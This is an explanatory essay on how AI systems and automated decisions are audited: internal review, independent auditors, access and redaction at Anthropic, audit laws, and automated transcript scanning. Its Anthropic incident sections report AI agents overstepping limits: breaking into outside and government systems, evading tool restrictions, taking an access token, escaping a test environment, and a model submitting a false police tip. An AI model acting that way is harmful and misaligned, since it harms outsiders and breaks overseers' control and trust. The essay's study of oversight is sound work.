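Banks faced a version of this problem before AI companies did. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued guidance (SR 11-7) on the models banks use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. It called for "effective challenge", in which objective, well-informed people look critically for a model's weaknesses and can get the model changed. According to the guidance, these reviewers need competence, influence and the right incentives.

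Internal reviewers tend to do well on competence. The screener's auditor found the transcription limit because an engineer mentioned billing in passing, and an outsider working from documents on a two-week contract might never have had that conversation. But insiders often share assumptions with the people they review. If the auditor had spent the previous year configuring the transcription software, she might have thought the 30-minute limit too obvious to test. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before former members of a technical team audit its work.

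Internal reviewers can also have a lot of influence, because the organisation can act on their findings without a court order or a regulator's approval. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests of them, after finding that its models had broken into outsiders' systems during tests. A third-party auditor could have recommended a pause, but only the company could order one immediately. But managers can also decide to do nothing, and a reviewer without their support has little recourse.

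The main weakness of internal review is the auditor's incentives. An auditor who delays a product may cost her colleagues their bonuses, and she may hope to join their team one day. SR 11-7 recommends separating the people who challenge a model from those who develop it, and designing pay to reward criticism. The three lines model goes further for internal auditors by having them report to the board, and it helps if the board also controls the pay and dismissal of the head of internal audit. This protects auditors from a head of recruitment who dislikes a finding, but much less from a board that wants the product released. Gomez and colleagues note that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies still led by their founders.

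Outsiders could reward organisations that audit themselves properly. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American courts defer to government agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This would give agencies a legal reason to want audits that are thorough but also favourable, so courts would need some way to check that a favourable audit was thorough.

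The last objection is that organisations can keep their findings private. In May 2026 Google's Gemini guessed login details and got into three real companies' websites during a security test. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Google said the model stopped each time. Defenders of confidential reviews can reply that staff speak more freely in private and that publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. These are good reasons to withhold details, or to delay publication until the owner has repaired the flaw, but they don't justify failing to tell the people affected.

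### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes how models working on real websites exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

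The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description, and submitted the form without a name. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

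Anthropic found the tip in its own records on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. It told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ), and they called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the submission only when they searched the website's records after hearing from Anthropic. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

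This case shows the value of access to internal records. The police had the text of the tip, but nothing in the anonymous form showed that a language model had written it. Anthropic had the transcript that connected the tip to the model. The police's records agreed with Anthropic's, so there is evidence from outside the company that this submission happened. It is harder for outsiders to check whether Anthropic found all the similar cases, and the company describes them only as the ones it has identified "to date".

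The speed of detection was much less impressive, and the police tip wasn't unusual. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in July, the earliest from April, and had looked for them only after a similar incident at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. An organisation can read its own logs at any time, but Anthropic took between two and seven months to find these incidents.

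A search tends to find only the kind of event its designers had in mind. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. Claude Haiku 4.5 did neither when it entered the false tip in the police form, because its task already involved using live websites. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, among other things, and reported the results on 9 September, more than seven weeks after the false tip. Even if the search covered that transcript, a reviewer looking for break-ins might reasonably have passed over it.

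Anthropic used its power to make changes. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment, and said it was changing how it trains its models. It also built software that blocked every case in the report when the company tested it. Because the engineers already knew those cases, this result is weaker evidence than a test on incidents they had never seen would provide.

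Anthropic and the police also judged the seriousness of the tip differently. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that Claude appeared to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. The police stressed the seriousness of an AI system posing as someone with knowledge of a murder. Both could be right, since Anthropic was describing the damage done and the model's apparent aim, while the police were concerned with the damage a believable tip could do. In a purely internal review, only Anthropic's view would have determined how urgently to respond. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

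### What the companies' own figures can tell outsiders

Anthropic also publishes rates from its routine monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (individual model outputs). It puts clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each at under 0.0002%. At these rates, a million completions would contain fewer than 100 attempts to get around a restriction and fewer than two cases of clear dishonesty.

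These rates include only what the monitoring found. If it detects half of all incidents and raises no false flags, the true rates are twice as high, so an outsider needs to know the detection rate before comparing two companies or two models. They also need to know the share of traffic covered, because a company that monitors only a tenth of its agents' work could report the same rate as one that monitors everything, while leaving most incidents undiscovered. A simple count is even harder to interpret. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, but six incidents could be reassuring among a billion transcripts and alarming among a thousand.

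Some American politicians have asked Anthropic, in a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, about its internal rules for escalating incidents to leadership and reporting them to affected parties and the government. Clear rules would help people who, like the Philadelphia police, don't know that anything has happened to them. But a reporting deadline that starts when the company finds an incident could have shortened only the last nine or ten days of the police's wait. To shorten the 72 days before that, Anthropic would have had to review the transcripts sooner and look for false form submissions as well as break-ins.

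## Review by independent third-party auditors

An outside auditor could have found the false police tip before Anthropic did only with access to the transcripts and a rule that counted false form submissions as failures. The auditor would also have needed to be free to publish the finding without risking their next contract.

An audit can fail if the auditor lacks access, agreed criteria, or independence in her appointment and pay. At the company with the interview screener, transcripts stopped at 30 minutes and 11 applicants lost their chance on incomplete evidence. Suppose an outside auditor examines the same month:

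- If the employer chooses and pays her each year, she may find the 11 applicants and leave them out of the public summary, because the employer can hire someone more lenient next time.
- If a regulator pays her but the employer gives her only transcripts and scores, she will find that every score fits its transcript. She has no sign that some interviews went on for longer.
- If she also has the recordings, but nobody has decided whether a score must reflect the whole interview, she can report that 50 transcripts are short. The employer can reply that 30 minutes is plenty.

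### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Principal independence is the degree to which the party that controls and pays the reviewer is separate from the party under review. An employee has very little. An outside firm has more, but the company under audit usually selects it, pays it and can replace it. An auditor has more still if a regulator assigns it and pays it from a common fund.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the factory hires. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that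 an honest one would cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common type in the study. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

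The engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. These are the results there for airborne particles:

| Reading | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions.

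This is unusually good evidence because the researchers assigned plants at random and had an independent measure of the truth. But they introduced the changes as a package that also nearly doubled the auditors' pay, so nobody can tell how much randomly assigning auditors would have achieved alone. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. Few AI auditors report to anyone with such power. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator took part in the study from the start, and the findings supported recommendations for better auditing.

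Repeat checks should be easier for decision records than for chimney emissions. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer can get different readings, whereas a well-protected decision record is the same ten days later. If the screener's auditor examined 300 records, a second reviewer could re-examine 60 of them without telling the first auditor which ones.

Finance has the same conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies' credit ratings for the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

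Working for free removes only part of the pressure on an auditor to please the company it reviews. METR, a nonprofit, took no payment from Anthropic for its reviews in 2026. But METR acknowledges on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to their models and free use of them. A company that disliked a report could deny METR access for future reviews.

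### How much the auditor can see

AI companies and auditors mostly argue about access, specifically whether an auditor may see only a model's answers or also the calculations inside it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this access helps compared with more data or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many questions it could ask the model, and how large the probe was.

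| Audit question | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average decisions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More data and computing power |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal layers, especially the early ones |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models | Access to one internal layer |

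The first result is easy to reproduce on the screener. Suppose it passes 30% of men and 25% of women. If an auditor has records for 50 men and 50 women, her estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the gap or double it. With 5,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.9 points, and she can clearly detect the gap without seeing inside the model.

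The second question bears more directly on decision records, because a company that wants to look fair could show the auditor an answer given for a different applicant. Goyal and colleagues found that access to the model mattered most here. A tamper-evident log would also make the swap harder, so it might partly replace that access, though the study did not test logs.

The exact trade-offs probably won't carry over to real audits. The classifiers in the fairness test used only five input features and invented data. The probes learned from examples with known answers, which an auditor may not have. When Goyal and colleagues tested the lie detectors on kinds of lies absent from the detectors' training data, more access did not always help, though more computing power did.

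A real investigation this year had much tighter limits. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, only one outside team investigated. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators had little chance of reporting anything outside those seven questions, however important it was.

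### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much difference access can make. The work concerned the company's claims about its own research, not individual AI decisions, but METR was in much the same position as an auditor reviewing those decisions.

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that part of the February report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought a survey about use of the models was too small and coarse to show much about the overall risk. An outsider could make such a judgment mainly by examining the company's argument.

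METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, relying mainly on information Anthropic provided through scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then edit, and approved the final text. Letting a company correct errors is sensible, but readers of the published summary can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

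METR had much more access in its largest project at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described such access as "employee-like".

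METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. On one combined benchmark score, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

Inside access also allowed METR to compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure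 was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have imagined a lower number.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

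Readers of METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), can't check most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the assessment discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, given that the assessment was about how to develop AI faster, but the arrangement let the company under review decide what the public could see.

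METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Redaction doesn't always have such a large effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

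### What the auditor measures against

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to replace or substantially assist human judgement in hiring or promotion. Every year, these employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor may not have helped to build or use the tool or have a financial interest in the employer, but the employer or the tool's vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

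The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If the screener passes 30% of men and 25% of women, the ratio for women is 25/30, or 0.83. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might lose a case under ordinary discrimination law. The calculation also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor can follow the law without checking whether the screener marks down older applicants.

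For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool has enough influence to be covered. An employer might argue that recruiters make the real decisions, even if they never meet anyone the software scored poorly. Outsiders therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

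In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city agency responsible had relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in about two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists, and 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right agency. The agency had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies. Nobody had ruled on those 17, but the difference suggests that the agency's checks were weak.

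ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, including the competence and impartiality of their auditors. A management system is the set of policies and procedures by which an organisation controls its use of AI. The auditors check it against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate does not show that an AI system's individual outputs are correct. A hospital group could earn it because it has a sound procedure for investigating errors, and its dose adviser could still use a patient's weight from 11 weeks ago.

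### A proposal for frontier AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of audits for frontier AI companies. An auditor would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would address risks including deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

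Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would have a role in such a system, including METR, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks. They have relevant experience, but also an interest in demand for audits.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

| Assurance level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
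|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More about the company as a whole, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
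| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

By these descriptions, METR's September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 would probably fall under AAL-1. During its longer stay at Anthropic, METR had some of the access that AAL-2 requires, but it concentrated on one question. Current audits can't meet the top of the scale. After reviewing another Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer trying to game them.

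To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that companies can't look for the most favourable auditor. People would have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but its main recommendations don't include a specific method. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this is a major omission.

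Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the results of a company's preferred tests. They would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse once an assumption stopped being true. For example, an auditor's approval of version 4.2 of the dose adviser might lapse when the hospitals installed version 5. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic reviews, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

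### Laws and commitments at the end of 2026

The most prominent US commitment to outside audits is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, reached with the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its official name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes the approach as self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House's message to the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

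The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the White House then published:

| Deadline | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Engaged an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team |
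| 31 December 2026 | Published a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Convened independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord (an aim, not a firm promise) |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", which leaves most of the details to the contract. If the company writes the contract, it may also decide what the auditor can see and what counts as a failure.

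Illinois has passed an audit law, while California's SB 53 focuses on published safety plans and incident reports. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Under the EU's AI Act, outside assessors called notified bodies review some high-risk systems.

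Anthropic had started hiring or inviting outsiders before the December deadline. Besides METR, it named SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture will test that rule, because it has also partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Claude to business customers.

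### Objections to outside audits

There may be too few qualified auditors. METR's stay at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating it at all six signatories would take roughly 165 person-weeks, or a little over three years of one person's work. Broader audits would take longer, because METR was studying mainly one question at each step. Few people understand frontier models well enough to notice a misleading answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form consortia to combine their expertise, and that the field set up an accreditation programme, but they admit that it will be hard to grow quickly without lowering quality. The shortage is less serious for ordinary systems, since a competent statistician could do much of a bias audit of the screener.

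Companies can also look for a lenient auditor. Random assignment prevents this, but it works best when there are many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three firms can audit a frontier AI company, random assignment makes little difference to which one it gets, although a regulator could still stop the company from dismissing its auditor. A shortage of auditors may even help a good one, because losing a client matters less when several others are waiting.

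Critics also fear that a weak audit is worse than none, because it makes a company look safer than it is. The evidence from Gujarat only partly supports this. False reports were common, but the regulator knew the audits were unreliable and largely ignored them, so the main harm may have been wasted effort. The public is less likely than that regulator to spot a poor AI audit. Printing the assurance level on the front of a report would help, as would stating plainly what the auditor did not see.

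Someone also needs to check the auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" and criticises a "giant loophole" in the White House accord. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if the government required accredited auditors, but the question is still a good one. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002. That board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. An AI version could re-examine a sample of each auditor's work, much as the engineers did in Gujarat.

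Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets or information useful to criminals. They already take this risk with financial auditors and with security specialists they hire to attack their systems, and the same precautions would work in many AI audits. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. If a regulator had received METR's unredacted assessment, someone outside Anthropic and METR could have judged whether the redacted evidence supported the estimate.

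Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse an audit when the auditor doesn't need the secret information. Even if the screener's vendor refused to reveal how its model scores a transcript, an auditor could still measure the gap between men and women from 10,000 scores. To find the 30-minute limit, she would need only the lengths of the recordings and the transcripts, which are unlikely to be trade secrets.

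## Review by automated external systems

An auditor who has the lengths of all 10,000 recordings and transcripts could find the screener's 30-minute limit with a few lines of code. Checking whether each score reflects what the applicant said takes much longer, because it requires reading the transcripts. A language model can read them, so the auditor could cover all of October's interviews instead of a sample of 300.

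The review would count as external only if an audit firm or regulator chose the model, wrote its instructions and received the results directly.

### How a language model reviews a record

An audit firm that wants to know whether the screener's scores follow from the interviews first has to turn the hiring policy into criteria that a model can apply to a single record. "Every mark must follow from something the applicant said" is a better criterion than "Is the score fair?", which is too vague. If nobody asked about the skill being marked, the result is "not applicable".

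*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) shows how precise the instructions need to be. It describes a reviewer, built on a language model, that checks whether another model's reasoning agrees with its final answer. The instructions distinguish the conclusion the other model reached from options it only considered, because otherwise the reviewer might flag any model that considered a second answer. They also rule out judging whether the answer is factually correct.

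Long records are also hard to review, because a model can take in only so much text at once and may overlook details well before it reaches that limit. The firm could split a 50-minute interview by question and attach the job description and the criteria to each part. But if an applicant claims five years' experience in minute 4 and two years' in minute 45, the contradictory claims will be in different parts. A final pass over the notes from all the parts can find the contradiction if the notes mention both claims.

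For each criterion, the model then fills in a fixed form. Here is an invented example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Interview 2291 |
| Criterion | The mark for "handling complaints" must follow from an answer |
| Screener's mark and reason | 1 out of 5; "no example given" |
| Reviewer's result | Inconsistent |
| Confidence | Medium |
| Evidence | Lines 212–218, where the applicant describes calming a customer and arranging a refund |
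| Next step | Send to a person |

The evidence field lets a person check the result in a minute instead of rereading the whole interview. An ordinary program can also check whether lines 212–218 exist and contain the quoted words. This check catches invented quotations but not misleading ones.

Finally, the firm decides which results a person should review. It might choose all the inconsistent ones and any with low confidence. A model can be wrong even when its confidence score is high, so people should also read a random sample of the records it passed.

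### Tools in use

Britain's AISI runs tests of AI agents that produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. To automate the review, AISI and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, built Inspect Scout, a free tool that runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts in parallel. Each scanner looks for one thing, such as a model refusing a task or showing signs of detecting that it is being tested.

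AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends seven stages. Researchers choose a question, organise the transcripts, read some themselves, narrow the question to signals they can look for, design a scanner, validate it against a correct answer or human labels, and only then use the results. If researchers keep adjusting a scanner until it matches the human labels, the final match is weak evidence of how well it will work on new transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) avoided this problem by developing scanners on one set of transcripts, some with deliberately inserted violations, and freezing the scanners before comparing their results with human judgements on another set.

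Docent, a similar tool from the AI oversight lab Transluce, helps users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a model can follow. The model applies the procedure to each transcript separately, and a later step groups the results. Transluce designed Docent's reports to cite every agent run behind each claim. *Transect* (2026) describes another tool that links its account of a long transcript to the source passages. An outside auditor needs these links because the company under review will want to see the evidence for any finding against it.

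Anthropic's Petri tests models in invented situations rather than examining records of real decisions. One model, the "auditor", invents a situation and holds a conversation with the model under test, and a second model, the "judge", scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 starting instructions on 14 leading models and passed the most worrying conversations to people for review. Petri's documentation warns that judge models may interpret the scoring criteria differently than the user intended, and recommends trial runs.

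Petri can test a model before anyone relies on it, but the model can often tell that the test is artificial and may behave differently as a result. Anthropic added software that makes the tests more realistic. Real decision records largely avoid this problem because they show what a system did in actual use. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that the tool is independent of any AI company, which should make it harder for one company to bias the tool in its own favour. The review is still internal, though, when Anthropic runs Petri on Claude.

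### Programs that check fixed rules

A simple program can check the hospitals' rule that a weight must be less than seven days old, without a language model. It subtracts one date from another and flags any result of seven or more. In the earlier sample of 200 dose records, it would find the same 41 old weights on every run. Inspect Scout can also run such programs. One example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) finds commands that didn't exist by searching the output of an agent's tools for a fixed pattern, and returns the number of each message where the pattern occurs.

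Such a program, however, checks only what someone wrote it to check. If a nurse copies an 11-week-old weight into today's notes, the program passes it because the entry now has today's date. A language model reading the notes may or may not spot the phrase "weight as at last admission".

A rule can also measure the wrong thing. Hillier's data on public web pages, discussed earlier, included 298 pages whose content changed between two visits. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, 294 of them stayed the same length. A program that compared only lengths would have caught only four of the changes. The screener's auditor would have the same problem if she relied on lengths alone, since a full-length transcript can still be full of wrong words.

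Fixed rules are therefore the sensible choice for any criterion that can be reduced to dates, totals or exact matches, and the language model can be saved for criteria that require reading. The rules also need so little computing power that they can run on all one million of the email sorter's monthly records.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Developers often measure an automated reviewer by how often it agrees with people, but this rate can be misleadingly high when faults are rare. Suppose a person and a model each flag 500 of the 10,000 interviews, with 250 in common. They agree on 9,500 interviews, or 95%, but a program that flagged nothing would agree with the person just as often.

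Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Two reviewers who each flag 5% of records at random would agree 90.5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If a model and a human reviewer each flag 5% of records and agree on 95%, their kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. A program that never flags anything would also agree with the human reviewer on 95% of records, but its kappa would be zero.

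*Reliability without Validity* compared 21 judge models from nine providers on three common tests, using about 541,000 judgements. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement. Models also moved by up to 14 places in the ranking from one test to another, so a model that did well on one kind of record might do badly on another.

The same study found that models could give very consistent judgements on repeated runs and still have a strong position bias, where the verdict depends on which of two answers comes first. Swapping the order of the answers would reveal this bias, but repeating the review in the same order wouldn't. The bias matters less for the screener if the model reviews each interview separately, but an auditor who asks which of two applicants deserved the higher score should ask in both orders.

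These tests mostly cover chatbot answers. Anyone planning to rely on an automated reviewer to check records of decisions about interviews or doses would need to test it on those records, with people who know the field.

### Rare faults and false flags

Even an accurate reviewer can be wrong about most of the records it flags. Suppose that 1% of the screener's 10,000 decisions are faulty, and that an automated reviewer has a detection rate of 90% and a false-flag rate of 5%:

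| | Faulty decisions | Sound decisions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (15%) are correct. Sound decisions outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the sound ones produces far more flags than a high detection rate on the faulty ones. If 20% of the decisions were faulty, about 82% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct.

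The review would still be useful. Reading the 585 flagged records at two minutes each takes about 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for every record, and finds 90 of the 100 faults. But reporting all 585 decisions as faulty, or reversing them automatically, would be a serious mistake, because only 90 of them are faulty. For the email sorter, the same rates would produce 58,500 flags a month, which would take about 12 full-time reviewers to read.

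Reducing false flags would increase the share of correct flags much more than detecting the last few faults would. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would make 17% of flags correct, compared with 65% if the detection rate stayed at 90% and the false-flag rate fell to 0.5%. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish both rates or neither, because a reviewer could reach a 100% detection rate by flagging everything.

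Faults can be much rarer in real searches. Anthropic's search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts in its first pass and eventually found four serious incidents. The flagged transcripts were far too many for people to read, so the second review also had to be automated.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

A second model could also check the screener's 585 flags, and the auditor could keep only those that both models raise. If the second model has the same two rates and its errors are unrelated to the first model's, the auditor would keep 81 of the 90 correct flags and only about 25 of the 495 wrong ones. About 77% of the remaining flags would be correct.

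Models that make the same mistakes would do much worse. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of faults that the two reviewers miss, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is then

*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

If both models read every interview and each misses 10% of the 100 faulty decisions, the formula gives about one decision missed by both at *r* = 0, five at *r* = 0.44 and ten at *r* = 1. It also works for false flags. If both kinds of error had a correlation of 0.44, about 232 wrong flags and 85 right ones would survive the second check, so only 27% of the remaining flags would be right instead of 77%.

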